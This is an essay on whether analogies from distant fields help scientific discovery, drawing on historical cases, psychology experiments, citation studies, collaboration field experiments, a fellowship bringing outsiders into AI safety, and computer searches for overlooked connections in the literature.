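Some scientists, however, left detailed records of their reasoning that show them using distant analogies. In 1997, Gentner and several colleagues examined how the astronomer Johannes Kepler used an analogy with light to work out how the sun could move planets without touching them. Light leaves the sun, can't be seen on the way, and has an effect where it lands, so he inferred that a moving power might do the same. He also considered where the analogy fails. For example, an opaque body blocks light, but a planet doesn't stop when another passes between it and the sun. Kepler returned to the analogy in books published over 25 years.

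The philosopher and historian Nancy Nersessian made a similar case for Maxwell, based on his papers of the 1850s and 1860s. Maxwell pictured a magnetic field as a medium full of spinning cells. Neighboring cells that turn in the same direction would rub against each other, so he put small rolling particles between them, like the idle wheels that engineers put between gears. The movement of these particles represented electric current. Nersessian argues that working through this model helped Maxwell reach his equations.

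Faulty memory can't explain these cases, because Kepler and Maxwell published the analogies while still developing their theories. But both men were writing for readers and may have tidied up their reasoning. Gentner and Nersessian's work is good evidence that distant analogies sometimes contribute to discoveries, but it can't show how often, because they chose cases in which analogy was prominent.

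Dunbar thought that the experiments with students underestimate people. Dunbar and Blanchette (2001), in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, report that scientists often based their analogies on shared structure rather than superficial resemblance. Their own experiments suggest that people use structure more when they have to produce an analogy than when a text has to remind them of one. This narrows the gap between scientists and students, but it doesn't make the scientists' analogies any more distant, since a gene in a clam and a gene in a parasite can share a deep structure and still both belong to biology. But Trench and Minervino found that matches based on structure alone stayed rare when people had to produce persuasive analogies from their own lives.

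Another objection is that routine meetings rarely include the founding of a field. Recordings of laboratory meetings would have missed the coffee break at which Sutton gave Watkins the paper on pole balancing, for example. Dunbar considered the related suggestion that distant analogies are more common when a field is young. He replied that his scientists were developing entirely new concepts, so distant analogies should have been frequent. But new concepts within molecular biology are not a new discipline, and his sample is small. If one in ten of the analogies scientists use to form hypotheses were distant, a sample of 23 would still contain none about 9 percent of the time.

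The recordings therefore describe ordinary research well, where scientists seldom take hypotheses from other disciplines and most useful analogies come from in or near their own field. We can learn much less from them about rare events, for which historical documents are still the best evidence.

### Comparing two examples

People can use distant sources that they fail to notice on their own, so training might help by making them easier to notice. Synectics, a brainstorming method that William Gordon described in a 1961 book, trains groups to look for analogies outside the area of their problem. Psychologists have better evidence for a simpler exercise, comparing two examples before meeting a third.

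Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, first tried to help students learn a general principle from a single story. They asked some students to summarize the story and told others the principle, but neither approach helped much. They then gave students two stories, such as the one about the fortress and one about putting out a large fire from several sides, and asked how the stories were alike. Both before and after a hint, these students solved the radiation problem more often than students who had read one such story and an unrelated one.

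Gick and Holyoak attribute this to a schema, a general description of what the stories have in common, that people form by comparing them. Here the schema is that many weak forces from different directions can replace one strong force that would do damage. It doesn't mention soldiers or fire, so a problem about rays can bring it to mind. Like Gentner's "central force system", it has few details to discard when people apply it to a new problem.

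The quality of the comparison seems to matter, because people who better describe what two stories share are more likely to apply the solution elsewhere (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989). People who write good descriptions may simply be better at this kind of problem, but that can't explain why reading two stories helped more than reading one.

Comparison can also help people recall what they already know. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, asked people to compare two negotiations that used the same principle, and then to recall another example. Those who had made the comparison were better at recalling a case with that principle, even from their own lives. This is encouraging for scientists, who can't relearn their subject with future analogies in mind. A researcher might compare two versions of the present problem and then try to recall a third.

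In all these experiments, however, the psychologists knew the solution and chose examples that shared it. A scientist with an unsolved problem doesn't know which examples to compare. Two failed experiments may have a dozen things in common, and the most obvious may not be the one that matters.

### What experts notice

Expertise also makes sources easier to find. Goldwater and colleagues asked people to complete the sentence "A balloon floating is like ___ because ___". A helium balloon rises because it is less dense than the air around it, and differences in density also help explain how rock moves inside the earth, so the researchers expected geoscientists to think of this cause without prompting. They counted answers such as "hot water in a cold sea" as analogies based on the correct cause, but not "flying a kite", where the reason given was that both are in the air.

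The other participants were vision scientists and people without science degrees. Half of the versions simply asked for an analogy, and the other half asked for one based on a shared cause. For comparison, the researchers used a second sentence, about catching a cold, because its cause is common knowledge and unrelated to geoscience.

| Share giving an analogy based on a shared cause | Balloon, no prompt | Balloon, prompt | Cold, no prompt | Cold, prompt |
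|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert geoscientists | 79% | 79% | 8% | 55% |
| Less experienced geoscientists | 48% | 54% | 13% | 51% |
| Vision scientists | 4% | 71% | 18% | 86% |
| People without science degrees | 3% | 16% | 8% | 36% |

Most of the vision scientists could explain why a balloon floats, but they rarely thought of the explanation until someone asked for a cause. The expert geoscientists thought of it readily, but they lost this advantage when the subject was the common cold. Goldwater and colleagues conclude that experts get used to seeing events in terms of their field's principles, so those principles come to mind whenever a new event fits them.

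The geoscientists answered at a geoscience conference, where they may already have been thinking about density. This can't fully explain the result, because the less experienced geoscientists were at the same conference and did worse. The groups also received slightly different instructions, and only about a third of the vision scientists who opened the survey finished it. But the gap between 4 and 79 percent is too large for these details to explain.

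Expertise seems to help people recognize their own field's principles in unfamiliar material, but not find an unfamiliar field's principles when they need them. This may help explain who makes distant analogies. A geoscientist who hears about a problem in biology may be more likely to connect the two fields than a biologist who searches alone for help from geoscience. Goldwater and colleagues tested only everyday events, so applying their finding to research is a guess.

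People who study several sciences may have the habit more widely. Goldwater and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students sorted descriptions of natural and social phenomena. Students in a demanding program that combined several sciences grouped the descriptions by causal pattern, such as putting examples of positive feedback from biology and economics together, while social science students grouped them by field. The program may have taught this way of sorting or attracted students who already thought like that.

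### Near and far sources in design

Even if training makes people better at finding distant sources, the resulting ideas may not be better. This is easier to study in design than in discovery, because many people work on the same problem and judges can compare the results. Someone trying to reduce electronic waste could start from a near source, such as small projects that already recycle electronics, or a distant one, such as edible food packaging.

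Chan, Dow and Schunn's *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources* (2014) analyzed hundreds of concepts from a dozen design challenges on a website where participants listed the sources that had inspired them. A computer estimated how far each source was from the problem by comparing the words in their descriptions. Concepts that cited sources did better with the judges than those that cited none, but concepts with nearer sources tended to do better than those with distant ones. The University of Pittsburgh's *Where’d You Get That Great Idea?* concludes that people who need inspiration shouldn't "just go off and talk to random people".

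Chan's dissertation, *The Impact of Sources of Inspiration on the Genesis of Innovative Ideas* (2014), argues that relying too much on distant sources can harm ideas, and that good ideas can come from very near ones. Chan and Schunn (2015) describe studies as divided on whether the most creative ideas come from outside the area of the problem. One difficulty is that some experiments may mainly measure how unusual an idea is, which doesn't show whether it is useful.

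Chan and Schunn (2014), in *The Impact of Analogies on Creative Concept Generation*, studied the brainstorming conversations of a professional engineering team. After a distant analogy, the team produced concepts faster, and those concepts were more similar than usual to the ones before it. Chan and Schunn had expected distant analogies to send the team in a new direction, but the engineers seem to have used them to explore an idea they already had.

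A source can also narrow people's thinking. In an experiment by Gick and Holyoak, people who read the fortress story proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions to the radiation problem, compared with 2.12 among people who read no story. Two percent of the story's readers suggested shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28 percent of the others. The story led to a good solution in that experiment, so the loss did little harm. In another experiment, students first made up their own plans for the general, and many had him send small groups down a single road one after another. Ten of these 24 students then proposed spreading the rays out over time, which would hurt the healthy tissue as much as the tumor.

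The results from the design website have two limitations. Participants chose their own sources, so those who chose distant ones may have been less skilled or stuck. The analysis also measured how often concepts impressed the judges, not how good the best concepts were, so distant sources would do badly if they usually failed, even if they occasionally led to something exceptional.

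## Does crossing fields raise the impact of research, and can institutions bring it about?

To find out whether distant sources occasionally lead to something exceptional, researchers need far more cases than a design website can supply, and published papers provide them. Researchers can count each paper's citations and look separately at the "hits", the small share cited most. Two large studies of this kind seem to contradict each other.

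*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) examined about ten million biomedical papers. Of the papers whose authors had gone farthest from their usual journals, about 35 percent were among the 10 percent most cited from their year, 3.5 times the rate for a random paper. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4 percent were among the 5 percent most cited, compared with 2.2 percent of those farthest from it. Hill, Yin and colleagues call this decline the pivot penalty.

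### Two kinds of distance

Shi and Evans measured how far a paper's authors had traveled to reach its readers. Their computer model sorts journals into groups that roughly correspond to scientific fields, and gives each journal a probability of belonging to each group. If θᵢ is the list of probabilities for a journal where an author has published before, and θᵥ is the list for the journal where the new paper appears, the distance between them is

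1 − θᵢ·θᵥ

The dot means multiplying the two probabilities for each group and adding up the results. For each paper, Shi and Evans averaged this distance over all the journals in which its authors had published, and called papers with a large average "expeditions".

Suppose there are only two groups, biology and computing. A biology journal belongs to biology with probability 0.9 and to computing with probability 0.1, and a computing journal has the reverse probabilities. A biologist who publishes in the biology journal again has traveled a distance of 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.18. A computer scientist who publishes in the biology journal has traveled 1 − (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.82.

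Hill and colleagues instead compared the journals a new paper cites with the journals its author cited in earlier papers. Their measure is 0 if the proportions are the same and 1 if the two lists have nothing in common. Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cited journal A 40 times and journal B 30 times. Her new paper scores 0.2 if it cites only A, 0.4 if it cites only B, and 1 if it cites only journals she has never cited before.

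The two measures can disagree about the same paper. A statistician who applies her usual method to brain scans might cite mostly statistics journals but publish in a neuroscience journal. Her move is large by Shi and Evans's measure but small by Hill's. Shi and Evans may therefore have found a benefit for people who take what they know to a new audience, while Hill and colleagues may have found a penalty for people who leave what they know behind. This explanation would fit the experiment in which geoscientists easily recognized their own field's principles in unfamiliar material. Computing both measures for the same papers would test it.

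Shi and Evans's formula could also inflate their result. If a general journal belongs equally to ten groups, the distance to it is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for authors from any field. By this measure, a biologist who publishes there has gone farther than the computer scientist in the example who moved to biology. *Nature* and *Science* publish work from many fields, and their papers are cited often. If the model spreads these journals over many groups, some of the most successful expeditions may just be good papers in famous journals. The figure of 3.5 comes from a simple comparison of hit rates that doesn't adjust for this.

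The contradiction doesn't extend to patents. Shi and Evans found no significant connection between expeditions and highly cited patents. Their explanation is that patent examiners don't enforce the boundaries between fields, so inventors cross them all the time. Hill and colleagues found a pivot penalty for patents too.

### Papers that never appeared

Another possible explanation is that journals reject most attempts to cross fields and publish only the best. Shi and Evans acknowledge that they studied only papers that had passed peer review, and they expect the impact of surprising papers to depend on the skepticism those papers had to overcome.

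Suppose scientists write 1,000 papers for journals in their own fields and 1,000 for journals in distant ones. Journals accept 800 of the first group, and 80 of these (10 percent) become hits. They accept only 200 of the second group, but 70 of these (35 percent) become hits. Among published papers, the distant ones are 3.5 times as likely to be hits. But a scientist deciding what to write would have a slightly better chance of a hit within their own field, 8 percent compared with 7. Nobody knows the real numbers, because rejected papers rarely leave a public record.

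Selection could explain the benefit that Shi and Evans found, but it can't explain the penalty that Hill and colleagues found. If reviewers are harder on outsiders, the outsiders' papers that get published should be better than average and have a higher hit rate, but Hill and colleagues found a lower one. According to Nature Asia's summary of the study, large moves also made papers harder to publish, so the full penalty for a large move is probably greater than the citations of published papers suggest.

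### A conventional base

A paper can combine distant subjects even if its author has never changed fields. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) looked only at the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals in a list, it compared how often papers published in the same year cited both journals with how often this would happen by chance. In 1980, for example, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia* much more often than expected by chance, and together with *Life Sciences* much less often.

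Each paper has a range of pairs, from common to unusual. Uzzi and colleagues called a paper conventional if its middle pair was more common than that of most papers. They called it novel if the most unusual tenth of its pairs occurred less often than expected by chance. Papers that were both conventional and novel were the most likely to reach the top 5 percent for citations within eight years. The table gives the share for each category.

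| | Some unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly very common pairs | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Fewer common pairs | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Conventional knowledge might help because it lets readers see what a new idea is for. Uzzi and colleagues point out that Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with the familiar subject of breeding dogs, cattle and birds. Newton presented his theory of gravity using accepted geometry instead of the calculus he had invented.

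Someone new to a field may not know which combinations of sources its members take for granted. Hill and colleagues found that papers far from their authors' earlier work did make little use of established combinations of knowledge, but this probably doesn't fully explain the pivot penalty. In Uzzi's data, papers with unusual pairs and no conventional base still had a hit rate of 5.33 percent, which is about average. The newcomers' rate of 2.2 percent suggests either that many of their papers also lacked unusual pairs, or that they had some further disadvantage, such as an author unknown in the field. But Uzzi's categories are broad, and the least conventional papers may have a hit rate below their category's 5.33 percent.

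Researchers can get a conventional base by working with an insider, as Dayan and Montague did when they wrote about dopamine with Schultz. Uzzi and colleagues found unusual pairs of cited journals in 49.7 percent of papers by three or more authors, compared with 36.1 percent of papers by one author, yet the larger teams' papers were just as conventional. Larger teams also produced highly cited papers more often at almost every mixture of novelty and convention, so their advantage does not come only from the combinations they make.

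### Late recognition

Citations can also be counted too soon after publication to measure a paper's impact. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together since 1980. It gave a new pair more weight if the two journals were rarely cited alongside the same other journals, because such a combination is harder to make. Of the papers published in 2001, 89 percent contained no new pair.

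Highly novel papers were more likely than others to reach the top 1 percent for citations, but also more likely to receive very few citations. They were less likely to be top cited in the first years after publication. Wang and colleagues give the example of a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann, who put a cutting device inside an electron microscope. The microscope scanned the surface of a block of tissue, the device shaved off a thin slice, and the microscope scanned the next layer. This made it possible to trace connections between nerve cells. The paper's references contained 171 pairs of journals. Nine of the pairs were new, and each joined *Nature Materials* with a journal in neuroscience, cell biology or physiology. The paper did not reach the top 1 percent in biology until 2012.

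Wang and colleagues also found that novel papers were more highly cited in other fields but not in their own. A scientist whose colleagues decide on her promotion after five years may therefore get little credit for a paper that later proves very useful to researchers in other fields.

Late recognition could account for part of the pivot penalty. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of the study by Hill and colleagues, which then had a different title, lists the timing of rewards among the alternative explanations. But a researcher can move to a distant field without writing a novel paper. A physicist who takes up a popular topic in biology and uses the methods everyone there already uses has combined nothing new, so there is no reason to expect recognition to be delayed. The review also questions the use of journals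 instead of fields to measure how far researchers move.

### Who pays for a move

The pivot penalty might exist because scientists tend to change direction when their work is going badly. Hill and colleagues tested this explanation using events that researchers did not choose, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Many scientists began studying COVID-19 in 2020, and demand for information gave papers on the disease more impact than usual. Even so, the farther a paper was from its authors' earlier work, the less impact it had.

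*Become a better you* (2021) found the opposite when it compared the average citations of early and later papers across each scientist's whole career. The more a scientist had changed direction, the more likely the later papers were to do better than the early ones, even after allowing for moves into fields where all papers get more citations. One explanation is that this comparison includes the years after a move. When someone settles in a new field, the penalty applies to their first few papers there. Papers after that no longer count as large moves by Hill's measure, but they do count in a comparison of early and late work. The comparison also leaves out scientists who moved and then stopped publishing. Scientists with unimpressive early work also have more room to improve, and perhaps more reason to move.

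Established scientists lose contacts and a reputation when they change fields. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, asked whether people who have not yet acquired either are also penalized for changing. They studied all 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at one large American university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5 percent, the applicant was changing fields.

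After allowing for grades, test scores and other differences, an average change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a typical 15 percent. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale had about the same effect. Students who had changed field also took longer to finish, and their rate of graduating at any given time was 10.7 percent lower. They published about as much as other students, got about as many citations, and were no more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort on either count.

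If admissions committees were turning away talented outsiders, the few they admitted should have done better than their classmates, but Xiang and colleagues found no sign of this. However, publications during and soon after a doctorate are an early measure, and Wang's results suggest that unusual work takes longer to show its impact. By that measure, Watkins's thesis would have looked unpromising for some years, because he left research within months of submitting it.

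A contact in the new field may help applicants. When one of an applicant's recommenders had published in the program's field, the admission penalty was 74 percent smaller. This difference was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance, but it was on the two alternatives. The recommender may have reassured the committee, or applicants who could get such a letter may already have known more about the field.

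### Closer subjects

The share of scientific citations that go to distant subjects has fallen since the 1960s. In *The conservative turn in science*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 816 million citations between 56 million papers published from 1960 to 2025. Each paper belongs to one to three of 252 subfields. The share of citations between papers with no subfield in common has fallen from 50–60 percent in the 1960s to 20–30 percent. The share between papers that have a subfield in common, but also each have one the other lacks, has grown from 20–40 percent to 50–60 percent.

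More subfields have come to cite each other over the same period. In 1960, about half of all pairs of subfields from different broad areas, such as the health and social sciences, had no citations between them. Now nearly every pair has some, but the connections have not become much stronger. Zhang and colleagues describe scientists as mostly crossing boundaries through a subject that both sides already know.

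Some of the decline may come from the data. Databases often lack abstracts for older papers, which makes it harder to assign them to the right subfields, and wrong assignments would make related papers look unrelated. New fields also bring distant subjects closer together. A citation from a computing paper to one on animal conditioning once linked two distant fields, but both papers might now belong partly to reinforcement learning. A successful transfer between fields would then appear as a decline in distant citations.

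### What these studies don't measure

These studies count journals and keywords, and none of them measures analogy. A scientist can cite a distant journal for other reasons, such as to use its data, borrow a laboratory method or disagree with it. Shi and Evans give the example of a 1997 paper on a computer program for searching protein and DNA databases. Its combination of cited journals was more surprising than that of 97 percent of papers, and it became one of the 15 most cited papers of all time. Biologists cite it because they use the program, which doesn't require them to see any likeness between cells and computers.

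The counts can also miss an analogy. The references in Sutton and Barto's 1981 comparison of learning rules, published in the journal *Psychological Review*, would have shown that they were reading both psychology and engineering, but not which ideas they carried across or changed. For distant analogies, citation studies can show at most how well research that reaches across fields tends to do, whatever it borrows.

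They also can't show that reaching across fields causes the difference in impact, because good scientists may be more willing to try it or better at getting it published. Experiments could separate these explanations. Nobody can assign scientists at random to have an idea that draws on a distant field, but researchers can choose at random which scientists meet.

### Ninety minutes in a room

Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) ran a field experiment at Harvard Medical School, reported in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. The school was offering up to 15 grants of $50,000 for new medical uses of advanced imaging, such as magnetic resonance scans. This work needs people who understand the machines and people who understand the diseases, and the two groups usually have different training. Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three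 evening meetings in early 2012.

The organizers randomly assigned the 402 participants to 12 rooms, four on each evening. Each person had a poster describing a medical problem that imaging might help with. For 45 minutes, half of the people in a room stood by their posters while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so pairs who had shared a room differed from other pairs mainly in having had the chance to talk.

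Of the pairs who had been in different rooms, 0.16 percent applied for a grant together, compared with 0.28 percent of pairs who had shared a room, an increase of 75 percent. The result was significant at the 5 or the 10 percent level, depending on the statistical model, so the true effect could be much smaller. Twelve rooms of about 33 people contain roughly 6,500 pairs, so an increase of 0.12 percentage points means only about eight more pairs applying together.

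The effect was especially strong for people who already worked in the same clinical area, such as two cancer specialists. As Boudreau and colleagues had expected, 90 minutes of conversation made it easier to find a partner, but people often found partners similar to themselves.

In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) followed the same scientists' publications for six years. Their data covered 306 participants who had worn electronic badges that recorded when two people stood face to face. These participants formed 15,817 pairs who had attended on the same evening.

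Their main result is that meetings worked best between people who were neither too alike nor too different. Talking led to 1.2 more joint papers for pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped, and to 0.98 fewer for pairs in the same area. The first figure is less reliable than it looks, because only 1.9 percent of the pairs (about 300) had partly overlapping areas, and perhaps 80 of those had shared a room. A few productive partnerships could produce most of the effect. Across all pairs, the correlation between sharing a room and later publishing together was practically zero.

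Lane and colleagues also tried to observe ideas moving from one person to another. Librarians and software assign standard keywords to medical papers. If one scientist had used a keyword before the meeting and the other began to use it only afterwards, Lane and colleagues counted it as transferred. For pairs who already shared between 3 and 11 keywords, talking roughly doubled the transfer. Talking made little difference for pairs who shared fewer or more. This measure comes closer to capturing the movement of ideas between fields than anything in the citation studies, although a new keyword could reflect a new disease to study as easily as a new way of thinking about an old one.

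Talking to a rival may make scientists less likely to cite that rival's work. Pairs from the same clinical area who had talked cited each other much less than pairs from more distant areas who had not talked. Lane and colleagues suggest that scientists who compete for the same grants and credit avoid drawing attention to each other's work.

### New neighbors in Paris

In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (2018), the economist Christian Catalini studied what happens when laboratories become neighbors and their scientists can run into each other for years. Scientists usually have some say in where they work, and those who want to work together may ask for nearby rooms, so it's hard to tell whether being neighbors leads to joint work or the other way round. At the Jussieu campus in Paris, asbestos removal forced laboratories to move over many years, and they had to go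 wherever there was space.

Once laboratories shared a location, they became 3.5 times as likely to collaborate. Most of the increase came from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. Moving laboratories apart again did not reduce their joint work, which suggests that distance mainly keeps people from finding partners. Laboratories that shared a location also grew more alike in their topics and the literature they cited, so the differences that made a new neighbor interesting may not last.

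A single evening at Harvard helped similar people most, while sharing a building in Paris helped those who would otherwise have been least likely to meet. People with different training may need more than an evening to discover that they have something to offer each other. But the Paris moves were not randomized, so Catalini had to assume that the order in which builders cleared asbestos had nothing to do with which laboratories were about to collaborate. That assumption is plausible but hard to check.

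Cheaper travel may have a similar effect over longer distances. Catalini and two colleagues studied chemists in American cities before and after a low-cost airline began flying between those cities. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018) reports a subsequent increase in novel projects, higher-quality projects, and projects that combined skills from different subfields.

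Institutions can also organize joint work more formally by putting specialists in one department or connecting departments. Fu and Ding (2026), in *Embedding or bridging*, compared these arrangements in 489,409 papers that use artificial intelligence in other sciences. Papers that connected separate units drew on a broader range of knowledge than those from a single unit but studied problems that were hardly more novel. Broader papers were not reliably cited more, either. Papers that joined several scientific units, or units of several kinds, were cited more, while those that joined units oriented toward artificial intelligence had the greatest breadth. As in the citation studies, the researchers or their employers chose the arrangement, so these differences may reflect who works in which kind of unit.

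The experiments and the moves in Paris show that institutions can increase the number of people who work together, at modest cost. It is less certain whether they can increase the number of ideas that cross between distant fields, and nobody running these studies checked whether the joint work contained an analogy.

### A fellowship for outsiders

Some programs try to bring in ideas from other fields by recruiting researchers from those fields. Since 2022, the PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has recruited researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics, economics and law to work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Fellows spend about three months on a project with a mentor who already works in AI safety.

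The organizers reason by analogy. Brains, ecosystems and markets all produce intelligent behavior, and scientists have studied them for much longer than they have studied advanced AI. What scientists have learned about them may suggest inferences about AI systems, including systems that nobody has built yet.

The design fits much of the evidence on crossing fields. Fellows apply the expertise they already have to a new problem, as the statistician did with her brain scans. A mentor can tell them what the field takes for granted, which may supply the conventional base that newcomers tend to lack, and can later vouch for them, like the recommenders in Xiang's study. Three months also gives two people with different training more time to understand each other than an evening does, though much less than the five years Barto and Sutton had at Amherst.

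PIBBSS can point to at least one clear transfer from another science. In 2024, the neuroscientist Adam Shai, then a PIBBSS affiliate, and several colleagues published *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They started from computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed about what an observer must keep track of to predict a process. Suppose a process has three hidden states and produces one symbol at a time. An ideal observer assigns a probability to each state and revises all three after every symbol. Because the probabilities add up to 1, each set of them corresponds to a point in a triangle, and for some processes the points form a fractal.

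From this, Shai and his colleagues drew the candidate inference that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, should come to represent the same probabilities when trained only to predict the next symbol. They trained a small transformer on such a process and recovered the fractal from its internal activity with a simple linear calculation. The theory worked as a formal template. But the research had begun with other funding before PIBBSS supported it, so it might have succeeded without the program. It also concerned a small network and an artificial process, and does not by itself make any AI system safer.

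A few good projects can't show how well the fellowship works overall. Most public information about its results comes from the organizers and participants, and successful projects get more attention than unsuccessful ones. Counting the fellows who stay in AI safety wouldn't show the fellowship's effect either, because applicants are already interested in the field and some would have entered it anyway. The organizers could learn more by holding a lottery among applicants who narrowly qualify, then comparing what the two groups had produced five years later. Because there are few fellows each year, they would probably need several rounds to detect even a large effect.

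## Can computers find analogies that already lie in the literature?

A meeting or a fellowship can introduce a scientist to a few dozen people, but a computer can search millions of papers. By 1959, Samuel and Bellman had published enough that someone who read both could have noticed that Samuel's checkers program and Bellman's method for planning successive decisions work in similar ways. Since the 1980s, researchers have been developing ways to search for such overlooked connections.

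### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers narrow until little or no blood gets through. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help. He had done no experiments, and nobody had suggested it in print. He got the idea by combining 25 medical articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compares the two groups of articles.

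*EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, describes the steps. Swanson began with articles on Raynaud's, a few of which reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red blood cells unusually stiff. He then searched the literature on these properties of blood for titles that did not mention Raynaud's. There he found that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. The argument has two links:

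fish oil → thinner blood and more flexible red cells → relief from Raynaud's

Swanson labeled the three parts A, B and C. One literature connects A with B and another connects B with C, so someone who reads both can infer that A may affect C. He checked citations to find out whether anyone had already made this inference. If neither literature cites the other, and no third article cites them together, the connection is probably new. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) acknowledge in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that this shows only that nobody had published the idea, since someone may have thought of it privately.

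A clinical trial soon followed. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes 32 patients who took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil without knowing which. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before cold brought on an attack had risen from 31 to 47 minutes. The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another disease. Among these patients, researchers could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because if the oils made no difference and six of these 20 patients were going to improve anyway, five or more of the six would be in the fish-oil group about 12 percent of the time.

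Swanson (1989) presented the trial as support for his method in a letter to the journal that had published his comparison of the two literatures. But a later review of 20 trials of alternative treatments for Raynaud's, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement. Three of the trials tested essential fatty acids, the group of fats that fish oil supplies, though most of the 20 were of poor quality. Swanson's idea was new and worth testing, but it's still uncertain whether fish oil helps.

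By 1996 Swanson and the medical researcher Neil Smalheiser had published seven such cases. In one, 11 indirect links suggested that a lack of magnesium contributes to migraine, and more than 12 research groups later reported evidence for this. Swanson and Smalheiser had also written a program, ARROWSMITH, which takes the titles of articles on A and on C and lists the words that appear in both sets, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative words. A person with medical knowledge then has to decide which shared words might be links in an argument.

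### Why this is a chain and not an analogy

Swanson connected fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome through the thickness of human blood, which both literatures discuss. His argument works even though fish oil doesn't resemble Raynaud's syndrome. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* classes his scheme as transitive inference, meaning reasoning from A to B and from B to C. In an analogy, by contrast, the two sides may have no object in common. Thomson could connect temperature and electric potential, which are different quantities, only because each is related to its surroundings in the same way.

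An analogy fails if the relation that holds in the source doesn't hold in the target, whereas Swanson's chain fails if one of its links is weak or if something else cancels its effect. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing attacks. Different links can also suggest opposite effects. Clinical evidence suggested that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect link suggesting that it could make patients' thinking worse.

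Searching for shared words is of little use for finding distant analogies, because the two fields may describe the same relation in different words. For example, the titles of Samuel's "Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers" and Bellman's "A Markovian Decision Process" have no words in common.

### Same purpose, different mechanism

One way around differences in vocabulary is to separate the problem a document addresses from its solution. In *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining*, Hope, Kittur and colleagues (2017) tried this with 8,500 product ideas from Quirky, a website for inventors. They paid people to mark the words in each description that stated the product's purpose and those that stated its mechanism, or how it works. From these examples, a neural network learned to turn a description into two lists of numbers, one for purpose and one for mechanism.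 Products with similar purposes get similar numbers on the first list. The computer can then search for products that have a similar purpose to a given product but a very different mechanism.

Hope and colleagues' approach is much less detailed than Gentner's structure-mapping, which needs every relevant relation written out. They gave up that detail because nobody could write out the relations in thousands of messy descriptions.

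They tested the search by asking 38 people recruited online to redesign existing products. For one product, each person received 12 suggestions from the new search, for another, 12 from an ordinary keyword search, and for a third, 12 chosen at random. For a phone case that charges the phone, the keyword search returned other phone accessories, while the new search's results included a suit that generates electricity when its wearer pulls on pulleys. One participant who saw the suit suggested a case powered by movement.

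Five graduate students judged the ideas. An idea counted as good if it was feasible and would serve the same purpose as the original product through a different mechanism.

| Share of ideas judged good | New search | Random suggestions | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| By at least two of five judges | 46% | 37% | 30% |
| By at least three of five judges | 38% | 22% | 21% |

The test required a different mechanism, which somewhat favored the new search because it was designed to supply one. But random suggestions also came from products with different mechanisms, and they helped less. The result may explain why Chan and his colleagues had found that nearer sources led to better design concepts. Their measure of distance combined purpose and mechanism, and perhaps a good source is near in purpose and far in mechanism.

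Kang, Qian and colleagues (2022) applied the method to 1.7 million scientific papers in *Augmenting Scientific Creativity with an Analogical Search Engine*. They searched by purpose alone, because papers with similar purposes already used very different mechanisms. The program that identified purposes made many mistakes, so in the first study they removed about a quarter of the results as irrelevant before anyone else saw them. A later version was about as accurate without this step.

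Six engineering researchers then read papers found with queries about their own problems. Each read about 30 papers from the new search and 15 from a keyword search, in random order, and said aloud what ideas each paper gave them. One researcher wanted to move heat through semiconductors. A keyword search might suggest changing the material where two solids meet, which he already knew how to do. The new search found a paper on the metal fins that cool electronic devices, and he thought of building microscopic fins that absorb heat and turn it into useful energy.

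| Share of papers that led to | New search | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| An idea needing substantial adaptation | 32% | 12% |
| An idea to apply more or less directly | 2% | 19% |

The new search led to 53 ideas of the first kind and 3 of the second, while the keyword search led to 10 and 16. About a third of the papers from each search led to an idea, so the new search changed the kind of idea more than how often a paper produced one. Papers helped most when they matched the researcher's problem in general terms but differed in the details. However, Kang and colleagues classified ideas partly by how unfamiliar they seemed to the researcher, so papers from other fields were likely to score well. They also counted ideas without finding out whether any worked.

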